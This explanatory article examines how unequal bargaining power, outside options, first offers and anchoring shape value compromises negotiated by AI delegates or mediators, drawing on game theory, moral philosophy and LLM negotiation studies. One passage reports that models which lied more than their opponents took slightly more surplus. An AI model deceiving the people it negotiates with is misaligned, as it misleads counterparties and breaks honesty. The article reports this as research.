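# Unequal bargaining power in value compromises negotiated by AI

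## How bargaining power enters a compromise

Bargaining power is a party's ability to pull a negotiated agreement towards its own interests. Economists have studied it mainly in negotiations over wages, prices and trade. It also matters when people who disagree about what is right must live under one rule, for example when two communities with different beliefs share a school or an AI system. A value compromise is an agreement on such a rule.

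AI systems already do some negotiating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the retailer Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a marketplace for its San Francisco staff, and for one week its Claude models made every deal over the employees' belongings. Those deals concern goods and money, but the same systems can draft a set of rules as easily as a sales contract, and the people they act for rarely have equal bargaining power. Whether AI carries that inequality into a compromise about values depends first on what the inequality consists of, which bargaining theory defines fairly exactly.

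### What a bargain is

The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) defines a bargain as a situation in which two people can both gain by cooperating and have more than one way to do so. Both want a deal, but they disagree about which one.

Each party has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the party wants it. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Every possible agreement then corresponds to a pair of numbers, one for each party, and these pairs form a set, S. Nash assumes that S is convex, meaning that the parties can also agree on lotteries between deals. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who toss a coin because they cannot choose between the park and the cinema.

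The last ingredient is the disagreement point, d, which is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs stresses that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can cause disagreement by refusing.

A party's outside option is what it could get by leaving the negotiation. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party's gain from a deal is the deal's value to it minus the value of its outside option, and the surplus is the sum of all parties' gains. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that make no party worse off than its outside option would. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions to score language models and business students in negotiation exercises. It also allows for deal-breakers, which are outcomes that a party assigns a utility of minus infinity.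 Conflicts over values may contain many deal-breakers, which is one reason negotiating over values can differ from negotiating over prices.

Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and neither falls below the party's disagreement payoff. Nash derived the product from four conditions, or axioms:

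- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one party's utility does not change the deal. A party gains nothing by declaring that all its feelings are ten times as strong.
- Contraction independence: if some deals that the parties would not have chosen drop out, the choice stays where it was.

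The proof starts by rescaling the utilities, which scale invariance allows, so that failure is worth 0 to each party and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The original set of deals therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose utilities also add up to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality imply that the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and contraction independence implies that (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

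Nash described the symmetry axiom as expressing equality of bargaining skill, and he assumed that each party fully knows the other's tastes. His formula therefore accounts for what happens if talks fail, but not for either party's cleverness or eloquence.

### Two communities and one assistant

Suppose that communities A and B share an AI assistant and must divide 100 points of influence over its rules. Each community wants as many points as possible and values every point equally. If A gets *x* points, B gets 100 − *x*.

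If neither community has an outside option, both get nothing when negotiations fail. The Nash product is then *x*(100 − *x*), where *x* is one community's share of the say out of 100. It is largest when 100 − 2*x* = 0, at *x* = 50, so the communities get an equal say.

Now suppose A could run its own assistant, which would be worth 40 points to A. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (40, 0), and the product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*). It is largest when 140 − 2*x* = 0, or *x* = 70, so A gets 70 points and B gets 30.

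| A's points | B's points | Product without outside options | Product when A's option is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 20 × 40 = 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 40 × 20 = 800 |

The agreement is worth 60 points more than disagreement, and the two communities split that gain equally, at 30 points each. But A has more than twice as much say over the assistant as B. Much of the argument about power in bargaining is about whether to care about how the gains are divided or how much say each side has.

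In general, A receives (100 + d_A − d_B) / 2 points, so each point added to A's disagreement payoff adds half a point to its share of the deal. A also receives 70 points if it has no alternative but could inflict a 40-point loss on B if negotiations fail, since (100 + 0 + 40) / 2 = 70. A good alternative and the capacity to do harm affect the result in the same way. Both give A a threat advantage, meaning that it gets better terms because failure would hurt it less than it would hurt B. Philosophers disagree about whether such an advantage is fair.

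Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff, and the country's share falls from a half to a third when it becomes more risk-averse than the Union. In the assistant's case, if B's utility were the square root of its points, A would get about 67 points even without an outside option.

The split of 70 and 30 assumes that A can run its own assistant while the talks are stalled and still return to the table. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes what a party receives during a dispute from what it could get by leaving for good. The first belongs in the disagreement point, like each side's income during a strike. The second matters only if it exceeds what the party would get by staying. If A could get its 40 points only by leaving for good, B would have no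 reason to take the threat seriously, since A would be giving up a deal worth 50, and the split would stay at 50 and 50. If leaving were worth 60 to A, A would get 60 and B the remaining 40. Applied work often ignores this distinction and uses the exit value as the disagreement point. The paper also notes that other theorists have reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

### Four channels

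Nash's formula captures the bargaining power that comes from being able to walk away. It leaves out three other sources: who makes the first offer, who has the better agent and who argues better.

In theory, first offers matter because delay reduces the value of a deal. In the model that Binmore and colleagues present, the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the deal's value by a factor δ below 1. Rational parties agree at once, and whoever proposes first gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). If each round of delay removes a tenth of the value, the first proposer gets about 52.6%; if it removes half, about 66.7%. As the offers come faster and δ approaches 1, the advantage disappears. A party that could make all the offers would hold all the power. Anchoring, the pull of an opening number on the final result, is a separate psychological mechanism that can work on people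 who have no reason to hurry.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested speaking order among thirteen language models of the 2025 generation, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that speaking first was mostly a disadvantage. They estimated that when two evenly matched models haggled over a single price, the first speaker would get about 46 per cent of the surplus, leaving aside the advantages of being buyer or seller. They found no clear effect in either direction when models with extra planning tools negotiated over several issues. The first speaker did not have to name a figure, so these results provide little evidence about anchoring.

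An outside option helps a party only if its agent uses it. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of cases, while the strongest tier never did. A community with a good alternative could therefore lose the benefit of that alternative if a poor agent negotiates for it.

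A more capable agent can also win a larger share of a profitable deal, but capability does not guarantee one. When Liang and Xu replaced a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and left the seller's model unchanged, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Yet Alibaba's strongest Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27 per cent as a seller against the other companies' best models. Patience had the largest influence. The experimenters' prompts told each side how heavily to count delay, and this setting accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experimental design produced in the split. Classical theory treats patience as a characteristic of the party, but someone who sends an AI agent can choose how patient it is.

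Skill at instructing agents is also a source of bargaining power. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study of a marketplace in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, calls this skill "machine fluency". It varied considerably between people, and their personal characteristics predicted it.

In a study by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, an AI agent's advantage over humans depended on the task. GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus in a price negotiation against trained business students. In a job negotiation with several issues it took 46.2 per cent, a difference from an even split that could easily be chance. The job negotiation is closer to a value compromise, since each side can give way on what it cares about less. But the students had just been coached for that kind of exercise, so the coaching, rather than the type of bargain, may have protected them.

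Argument is the hardest channel to isolate. In Nash's model, the parties have nothing to argue about because they already know what everyone wants. Liang and Xu came close to testing the effect of argument directly by letting their agents exchange only numerical offers. This raised the buyer's share of the surplus between two GPT-5-mini agents from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while results for Google's mid-tier and strongest models shifted in sellers' favour. Words had therefore affected how the surplus was split, but the side they favoured varied by model.

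Some of what a model says in a negotiation may be false. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that models which lied more than their opponents took slightly more, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. This is a correlation, and AI judges counted the lies. Lying was often more frequent in price haggling, where claims about costs or urgency are hard to check. A claim about how deeply a community holds a conviction is probably no easier to check.

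### Delegates and mediators

An AI system can act for one side in a negotiation or between the sides. A delegate negotiates for one party, called the represented party or principal, and makes the moves itself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a delegate from two weaker forms of help, an advisor that proposes moves the person may reject and a coach that comments on moves the person has drafted.

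A mediator serves all the parties and proposes a common agreement. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediation because agents that each pursue their own stakeholder's interest can settle into a pattern that is bad for everyone. They think something in the system has to aim at social welfare.

When delegates negotiate, bargaining power can enter through all four channels, because delegates make offers, can leave, may negotiate better than one another, and talk. With a mediator, the parties no longer make offers to each other, although the mediator's first draft could anchor them all. The parties share the same mediator, but one may have better AI help in writing its submission.

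Bargaining power can still enter through the other two channels, how well each party does without an agreement and how well it argues. A party that does well without an agreement can reject drafts until one suits it. The mediator may even give the party this advantage unprompted. Kıbrıs notes that one can read a bargaining solution as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as a prescription, such as an arbitrator might issue. A mediator that recommends the Nash solution turns the prediction into a prescription, and would offer A its 70 points before A had threatened anything. A mediator also learns what the parties value largely from what they tell it. If long or polished submissions sway it, it favours the party that can write them.

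### Distorted compared with what?

Suppose that AI delegates for the two communities settle on 75 points for A and 25 for B. If the communities would have settled on 65 and 35 in person, A gets 10 points more than it would have without AI. A's excess is 25 points compared with the 50–50 split that parties of equal standing would have reached, and 5 points compared with the 70–30 split that rational parties with the communities' outside options would have reached. A claim that AI distorts a compromise means little unless it is tied to one of these benchmarks.

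The equal-standing benchmark removes differences in outside options before it applies a rule of division. Some evidence suggests that Nash's rule matches what people mean by a compromise in that case. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to choose the "best compromise" among health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. One proposal would save the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per medical visit, and another would save each group 51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a far larger product (132,651 against 10,201), so Nash's rule selects it. Where sum and product disagreed, 54 per cent of answers followed the product and 17 per cent followed the sum, while guessing would have given each a third. When participants saw the numbers in charts, the product's share rose to between 67 and 76 per cent.

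Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. For the shared assistant, both rules give the 50–50 and 70–30 splits. But in the version where B is averse to risk, Nash's rule gives A about 67 points, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about 62.

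The rational benchmark measures how well the agents bargained, given the parties' real outside options. Liang and Xu use it to compare their models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Computing this benchmark requires knowing every payoff, which is easy when the experimenters write the payoffs into the prompts. Nobody can specify the payoffs of two communities' convictions this way, so in value compromises the benchmark will usually be a rough estimate.

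To compare AI negotiation with negotiation without AI, researchers have people negotiate in the same setting. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives humans, language models and statistically rational agents the same bargaining task, so the models can be compared with both people and rational agents. In the marketplace studied in *Agentic Interactions*, results between agents were at least as unequal as results between people, although many had expected agents to make results more alike.

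A party can also gain from the other side's AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When some players used a delegate, those who did not earned 21.6 per cent more, because the delegates proposed trades that were good for both sides. A party can get a smaller share of the surplus and still end up better off, so a comparison with human bargaining has to report both the share and the result. Such a comparison also treats the human bargain as the standard, however unequal it was. If A would have bullied B into a 65/35 split in person, delegates that reach the same split count as having distorted nothing.

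## Two musicians who share a wall: should the stronger party get more?

Community B may have a fair complaint about a 65/35 split even if it would have got the same result without AI. That depends on whether a party should get more because it would lose less if the talks failed. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, and much of the argument goes back to an example of two musicians who share a wall.

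The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite presented this problem in his inaugural lecture in December 1954. Critics complained that moral philosophers had little to offer on practical problems, and he thought game theory could help. The printed lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), describes two neighbours: Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. When both play at once, they spoil each other's music. Braithwaite asks how they should divide the evenings.

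### Seventeen evenings to twenty-six

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) lists the two men's preferences, on a scale from 0 for a man's worst kind of evening to 1 for his best:

| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

The fractions express choices between lotteries. Luke's 1/2 for an evening of Matthew's trumpet means that he likes it as much as a coin toss between his best evening and his worst. Each man would rather listen to the other than have both play or neither play, so both want to take turns. Luke most dislikes both playing, while Matthew most dislikes silence.

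Braithwaite reached his answer geometrically. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes the method in words. With the payoffs above, it takes three steps.

1. Find a common unit. Luke's numbers and Matthew's are on separate scales, so nobody can yet compare them. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him the most he can be sure of, and a hostile one, which limits his neighbour to as little as possible. Braithwaite assumed that both men gain equally by switching from caution to hostility while the neighbour stays cautious. On the original scales Luke gains 0.368 from the switch and Matthew 0.307, so Matthew's numbers have to be multiplied by 1.2.
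2. Find out what happens if the men fight. Each now tries to do as well as possible compared with the other. Luke's best choice is to play whatever Matthew does, and Matthew's is to play whatever Luke does. Both therefore play, which leaves Luke with 0 and Matthew with 1.2 × 1/9, or 2/15.
3. Share the gains equally. If Luke plays alone on a fraction *p* of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke's payoff is 1/2 + *p*/2 and Matthew's is 6/5 − 14*p*/15. Both men gain the same amount over the noisy outcome when *p* = 17/43.

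Out of every 43 evenings, Luke gets 17 and Matthew gets 26.

Matthew gets more because failing to agree is less bad for him. If the two men don't agree and both play, Luke gets his worst outcome, while Matthew gets one he slightly prefers to silence. Matthew therefore starts 2/15 ahead, and sharing the gains from agreement equally preserves his lead.

The division of evenings depends heavily on what happens when talks fail. Suppose the landlord forbids both men to play until they agree. If talks fail, the result is now silence, which is worth 1/6 to Luke and nothing to Matthew. Their tastes and the common unit are unchanged, but equal gains now give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

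Other bargaining rules give different numbers, but the landlord's ban helps Luke under each of them. These are Luke's shares of the evenings:

| Rule | Failure means noise | Failure means silence |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | 40% | 60% |
| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |

Under Nash's rule, Luke does badly even with the ban. He does fairly well on evenings when he only listens, and the rule counts that towards his gain, so his tolerance of the other musician's playing leaves him fewer evenings to play.

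Braithwaite's rule is better for Luke, but unlike Nash's, it needs the common unit. Suppes doubted that unit because Braithwaite had defended it almost entirely with geometrical arguments about symmetry, which might not persuade two quarrelling musicians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who use game theory think that any rule that favours one way of scaling people's utilities relies on a hidden moral judgement. Suppes still thought Braithwaite was right to use mathematics. He wrote that the calculation looks absurd for two musicians but would look less so for a union and a corporation.

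### Rawls and Barry against threat advantage

John Rawls (1958) objected to this result in a long footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, using a version of the case with different instruments. Suppose that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays, and that Luke plays violin sonatas. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, since he enjoys drumming over the violin as much as drumming alone. He has no reason to give up a single evening, and on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to play whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that giving people shares according to their threat advantage was hardly a principle of fairness.

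He thought the mistake was to start from the particular case and take everyone's preferences and positions as given. In his procedure, people first propose general principles for judging complaints, and the principles they accept bind them in future cases they cannot foresee. Each person therefore has to choose as carefully as if an enemy were going to assign him his place under those principles. Someone who might one day be the violinist would be unlikely to propose that whoever minds noise less should play more.

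Rawls did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational egoists behave. But his 1958 argument also assumes that the parties are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others, which leaves out the hardest cases. Later he made equality a condition of fairness. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later book in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls groups threat advantage with political power, wealth and native endowment.

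The political philosopher Brian Barry built the first part of *Theories of Justice* (1989), titled "Don't Shoot the Trumpeter!", around the musicians. It contrasts justice as a deal that benefits everyone, given the power each person happens to have, with justice as impartiality.

The economist Vittorio Pelligra, in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, explains Barry's case against the first idea. If both sides gain from a deal, that shows only that failing to agree would have been worse for both. If one side started with more money, time or power, the deal tends to lock that difference in. A theory that accepts the starting point can describe how power works, but cannot judge whether the result is just. Barry instead looks for principles that well-informed people of equal standing could not reasonably reject.

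Pelligra adds modern examples. A worker accepts compulsory overtime because his contract might not be renewed if he refuses. A poor town accepts a polluting factory because it has few other prospects, while the company can choose among dozens of places. In each case both sides are better off with the deal than without it, but one side would lose far more than the other if the deal failed.

Barry's test is harder to turn into a number of evenings, because people of equal standing might favour either an even split or one that leaves both men equally satisfied. The second option again requires comparing Luke's satisfaction with Matthew's.

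### Why the strong would keep the bargain

Rawls and Barry describe a fair agreement, but the stronger party also needs a reason to keep it. The philosopher David Gauthier made that problem central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a rational person has reason to follow a moral rule only if accepting it serves that person's own aims. A rule can meet this condition if everyone gains from it, but not if it leaves Matthew worse off than he would be with both men playing at once, however fair it looks to Luke.

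Even when a deal benefits both parties, one may gain more by cheating after the other has done its part. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* sets out Gauthier's answer, constrained maximisation, which is a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. People with this disposition can make deals that nobody would risk with a known cheat, so having it serves their interests. Critics reply that people cannot reliably tell who has it. For dividing the gains, Gauthier defended a rule that, with two parties, matches Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so under it Luke would get 36 per cent of the evenings.

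The game theorist Ken Binmore, who co-wrote the survey of bargaining models discussed earlier, wants an agreement that needs no special disposition. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), he argues that an agreement without an outside enforcer lasts only if no party can do better by breaking it while the others keep it. A settlement that ignores what the strong can do gives them a reason to break it, and if they do, the weak lose whatever protection it gave them.

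Insisting on an equal split can hurt the party it is meant to protect, as in the case of the two communities with a shared assistant. Suppose A could leave and run its own assistant, worth 60 points to it. If a mediator insists on a 50–50 split, A leaves and B gets nothing. A 60–40 split would have kept A in the arrangement and given B 40 points.

But the argument justifies only part of A's threat advantage. When A's alternative is worth 40 points, Nash's rule can give A as many as 70, yet A has a reason to stay at anything above 40. The risk of A leaving therefore sets a minimum for A's share, which many splits satisfy. A might still keep reopening the talks in the hope of getting 70, so an equal split is not perfectly safe. Binmore himself sees fairness as a way for people to choose among the many agreements that would last.

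Some evidence suggests that an equal split can become a stable custom without anyone enforcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a simulation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which pairs of agents claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good. If their claims add up to more than the whole, both get nothing. Strategies that earn more become more common. From most random starting populations, everyone ends up claiming half. When agents are slightly more likely to meet others with the same strategy, this happens in every run shown. But all the agents face the same payoffs, whereas Luke minds the noise more than Matthew does every time they bargain, so the simulation is weak evidence about their case.

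### An alternative earned and an alternative taken

Gauthier limits the starting point with a condition adapted from John Locke. People may not better their own position by worsening someone else's, unless they would otherwise become worse off themselves. Gains that break this condition must be taken out of the starting point. His reason is again compliance, since people who accepted bad terms under force have no reason to honour them once the force is gone.

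In the earlier example, Nash's rule gives a 70–30 split when A can use its own assistant, worth 40 points, while the talks are stalled. Gauthier's proviso does not change this split if A's members built the assistant with their own work and money and B would have been no better off without it.

Suppose that B used to have an assistant worth 40 points, but A seized the servers and now runs its own assistant on them. The current alternatives are the same as before, worth 40 to A and nothing to B, so a negotiator who knows only these numbers again proposes 70 points for A and 30 for B. Undoing the seizure changes the starting point to 0 for A and 40 for B, so A gets 30 points and B gets 70.

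So the correct split under the proviso depends on history, which a list of current payoffs leaves out. An AI delegate told only the parties' present alternatives cannot apply the proviso.

Rawls and Barry would object even in the first case, because A may have built its assistant thanks to greater wealth or more engineers, which its present members did nothing to earn. Gauthier agrees with them in rejecting advantages gained by theft or coercion, but he accepts an advantage that came from luck as long as A did not get it at B's expense.

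The proviso also gives no clear answer for the musicians. Without a neighbour, each man could play undisturbed every evening, which would be worth 1 to him. Each therefore worsens the other's position, and no division of the evenings can restore both to 1. To apply the proviso, someone must first decide whether Luke has a right to quiet or Matthew has a right to make noise, and that is a large part of their disagreement. Conflicts over values often have this difficulty, because one community may see harm where the other sees ordinary freedom.

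Like parties to a value compromise, the musicians need one rule for both of them, but neither thinks the other's music is morally wrong. People with moral convictions may sincerely prefer no agreement to a compromised one, but they may also exaggerate how little a failure to agree would hurt them. Under Nash's rule, exaggerating this gets them a better deal. Matthew, for example, would get every evening if he claimed that he minded playing over Luke no more than listening to Luke play alone. An AI mediator would have trouble telling whether such a claim was sincere.

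### A fair starting point for AI alignment

The same dispute arises in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, when people's values conflict. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system should add up everyone's preferences and satisfy the total. They want the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. They call this approach contractualist, in a broad sense that covers both Gauthier's theory and Rawls's.

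Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two accounts of what would make such an agreement fair. The first follows Gauthier and Binmore: an agreement may count as fair if everyone gains from it compared with a fair starting position, and if it meets some further conditions of symmetry. A gain over the status quo is not enough, since the status quo may be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding account, drawn from Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which the standards must be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. They leave the choice between the two to further work, so the fair starting position is a candidate condition in their theory, not a settled requirement.

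Their practical argument is hard to reconcile with either condition. They favour negotiated standards partly because largely self-interested companies and governments could accept them in the expectation of gaining. But a company that does well without an agreement may gain little from one negotiated as if it had no such advantage, and may refuse to take part. The more unequal the parties are, the harder it is to make an agreement both fair and attractive to the strongest.

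Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that when an AI system has little effect on outsiders, it is no great loss if negotiations fail and each party runs its own system. But a community that cannot build its own system would be left without one, and that weakness would have counted against it in the negotiations.

They also suggest that AI systems could follow the norms people would agree to in a negotiation, without anyone actually holding one. This would make a fair starting point easier to arrange, because the designer of an imagined negotiation can choose what happens if it fails, as the landlord did for Luke and Matthew. Delegates who bargain for real parties have to work with the outside options those parties have.

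The economist John Roemer doubts that bargaining theory would then add much. According to *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a review of his work in Times Higher Education, he concludes that bargaining solutions have moral force only after ethical constraints have heavily reshaped the bargaining situation, and by then it would be easier to derive the result from the constraints. A designer who decides whether failed negotiations lead to noise or silence has already made much of the moral decision. Under Braithwaite's rule, that choice alone moves nine of the 43 evenings from one man to the other.

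## First offers: a camera priced at 550 or 520 dollars

Nash's and Braithwaite's rules give the same division whoever speaks first. In most real negotiations, someone has to name the first figure, and anchoring then tends to pull the agreement towards it. If this also happens when AI agents negotiate, a party could gain just by proposing its number or wording early.

Anchoring works even when the number is meaningless. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe the classic demonstration, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People guessed 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

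### Opening prices between people

The best-known negotiation experiments are in *First Offers as Anchors* (2001) by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, who had MBA students bargain over a single number, such as the price of a pharmaceutical plant. The side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better price. To find a way to protect the side that moved second, Galinsky and Mussweiler told some of those students to think about the other side's alternatives to a deal, and others to think about the worst price the other side would accept. Both exercises removed the advantage of making the first offer.

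According to one theory of anchoring, a high asking price makes the buyer look for reasons that would justify it, such as a house's large garden or new bathrooms, and those reasons then stay in mind. Thinking about the seller's lack of other buyers could counter this by bringing up facts that support a lower price.

The groups were small, though. Orr and Guthrie list the correlation between first offer and final price in each group, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.30 among the 19 cases where students thought about the other side's alternatives, and 0.40 among the 16 where they thought about its worst acceptable price. With so few cases, both figures are consistent with no effect and with a fairly strong one. The exercise probably weakens a first offer's influence on the final price, but may not eliminate it.

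Orr and Guthrie also combined 19 results from 16 articles in a meta-analysis. The correlation between the first number and the final price was 0.497, so differences in the opening accounted for about a quarter of the differences in outcome. They infer that every extra dollar in the opening adds fifty cents to the final price, but that follows only if openings and final prices vary equally widely. The correlation was 0.54 when the opening was the only price negotiators could use as a guide, and 0.38 when they knew something about the other side's position. Among people with relevant professional experience, it was 0.37.

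These correlations compare high openings with low ones, so they don't show that going first helps. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) examined the two questions separately, using 374 results from 90 studies. Negotiators who opened did better than those who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and the estimate depends on how this bias is corrected. Three correction methods gave values between −0.13 and 0.10, indistinguishable from no effect, while a fourth gave 0.32. The correlation between the size of the opening and the final price was 0.62 before correction and stayed at 0.37 or more under every method. The evidence that a high opening goes with a high price is therefore much firmer than the evidence that going first helps.

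Ambitious openings also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied. In two further experiments, Petrowsky and colleagues had about 2,100 Americans play buyers facing openings of different sizes. In one, the buyers could pay at most 25 million dollars for a plant, and the seller opened at 21, 26, 31 or 36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angry, and angry buyers thought a deal was less likely. Buyers also saw a seller who opened high as more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller this way tended to offer more. An ambitious first offer can therefore make a party seem more powerful than it is.

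Making the first offer can hurt when the other side knows more. *When your anchor sinks your boat* describes a second-mover advantage in price bargaining when one party is much better informed. A seller who doesn't know what the buyer would pay may ask for less and lose the difference. In an article from Columbia Business School, Galinsky advises negotiators to find out the item's market value and what each side thinks it is worth before they make an offer.

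A first offer can also reveal too much. Petrowsky and colleagues give the example of a job candidate and a recruiter who both want the candidate to work in the same city. If the candidate asks for that city first, the recruiter can pretend to object and demand something in return for agreeing. On average, though, making the first offer did not put negotiators at a disadvantage. When there were three or more issues, first movers did slightly better than second movers, by 0.21 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

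People with more power are also more likely to go first. *Power, Propensity to Negotiate, and Moving First in Competitive Interactions* (Magee, Galinsky and Gruenfeld, 2007) found that negotiators with strong alternatives were more than three times as likely as those with none to say they intended to make the first offer. In another of its experiments, subtly reminding people of power made them nearly four times as likely to choose to speak first in a debate. A good outside option may therefore help a party both by letting it walk away and by making it more likely to name the first price. But according to Galinsky, negotiators with little power overcame that weakness when they made the first offer.

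### Asking prices between AI agents

An AI agent has no nerves to overcome before it opens, but an opening price may still affect it. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested this in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which one language model sells and another buys. In the simplest market, the seller asked either 550 or 520 dollars for a camera. Both prices were above what the buyer was willing to pay, so the two had to bargain. In a third version the buyer named the first price. The average final prices were:

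| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Every buyer paid more when the seller started higher. The extra 30 dollars in the asking price added 12.50 dollars to the final price for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two Pro models paid less when they made the first offer than when the seller did, but 1.5 Flash paid more. The averages come without margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

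The choice of buyer model mattered more than the first offer. When both faced a 550-dollar price, Gemini 1.5 Flash paid 36.80 dollars more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and when the buyers made the first offer, the gap grew to 63 dollars. A party represented by a weak model would have gained little from making the first offer.

Some agents could not stick to their offers. In one negotiation, a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered 480 dollars, lowered its offer to 475 and then 450, and finally agreed to 480. People rarely replace an offer with a worse one. Oh and colleagues argue that doing so weakens the buyer's anchor, because the seller cannot tell what the buyer intends to pay.

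The camera results are older than the 2026 paper. The same prices appear in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025). Google has since replaced all three buyer models several times.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring on more products and with models from more companies. They took 161 items from a collection of online bargaining dialogues. Each item had a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. They ran 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the baseline, neither agent received instructions about anchoring. In the second, the seller received an instruction to start above its target price. In the third, the buyer also received a warning that the seller would do this.

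The table shows where the average final price fell between the buyer's and seller's target prices, as a percentage calculated from the utility scores that Takenami and colleagues report. At 0 per cent the buyer pays its own target price, and at 100 per cent it pays the seller's.

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
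| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

With GPT-4o on both sides, a high opening offer got the seller almost exactly its target price. Warning the buyer helped in every case but never restored the baseline price. Studies of people have found much the same, and Orr and Guthrie say that knowing about anchoring is not enough to prevent it.

The experiment may overstate the effect of the first offer itself, because an instruction to start high could also make a seller's agent bargain harder for the rest of the conversation. AgoraBench comes closer to isolating that effect because its experimenters fixed the asking price.

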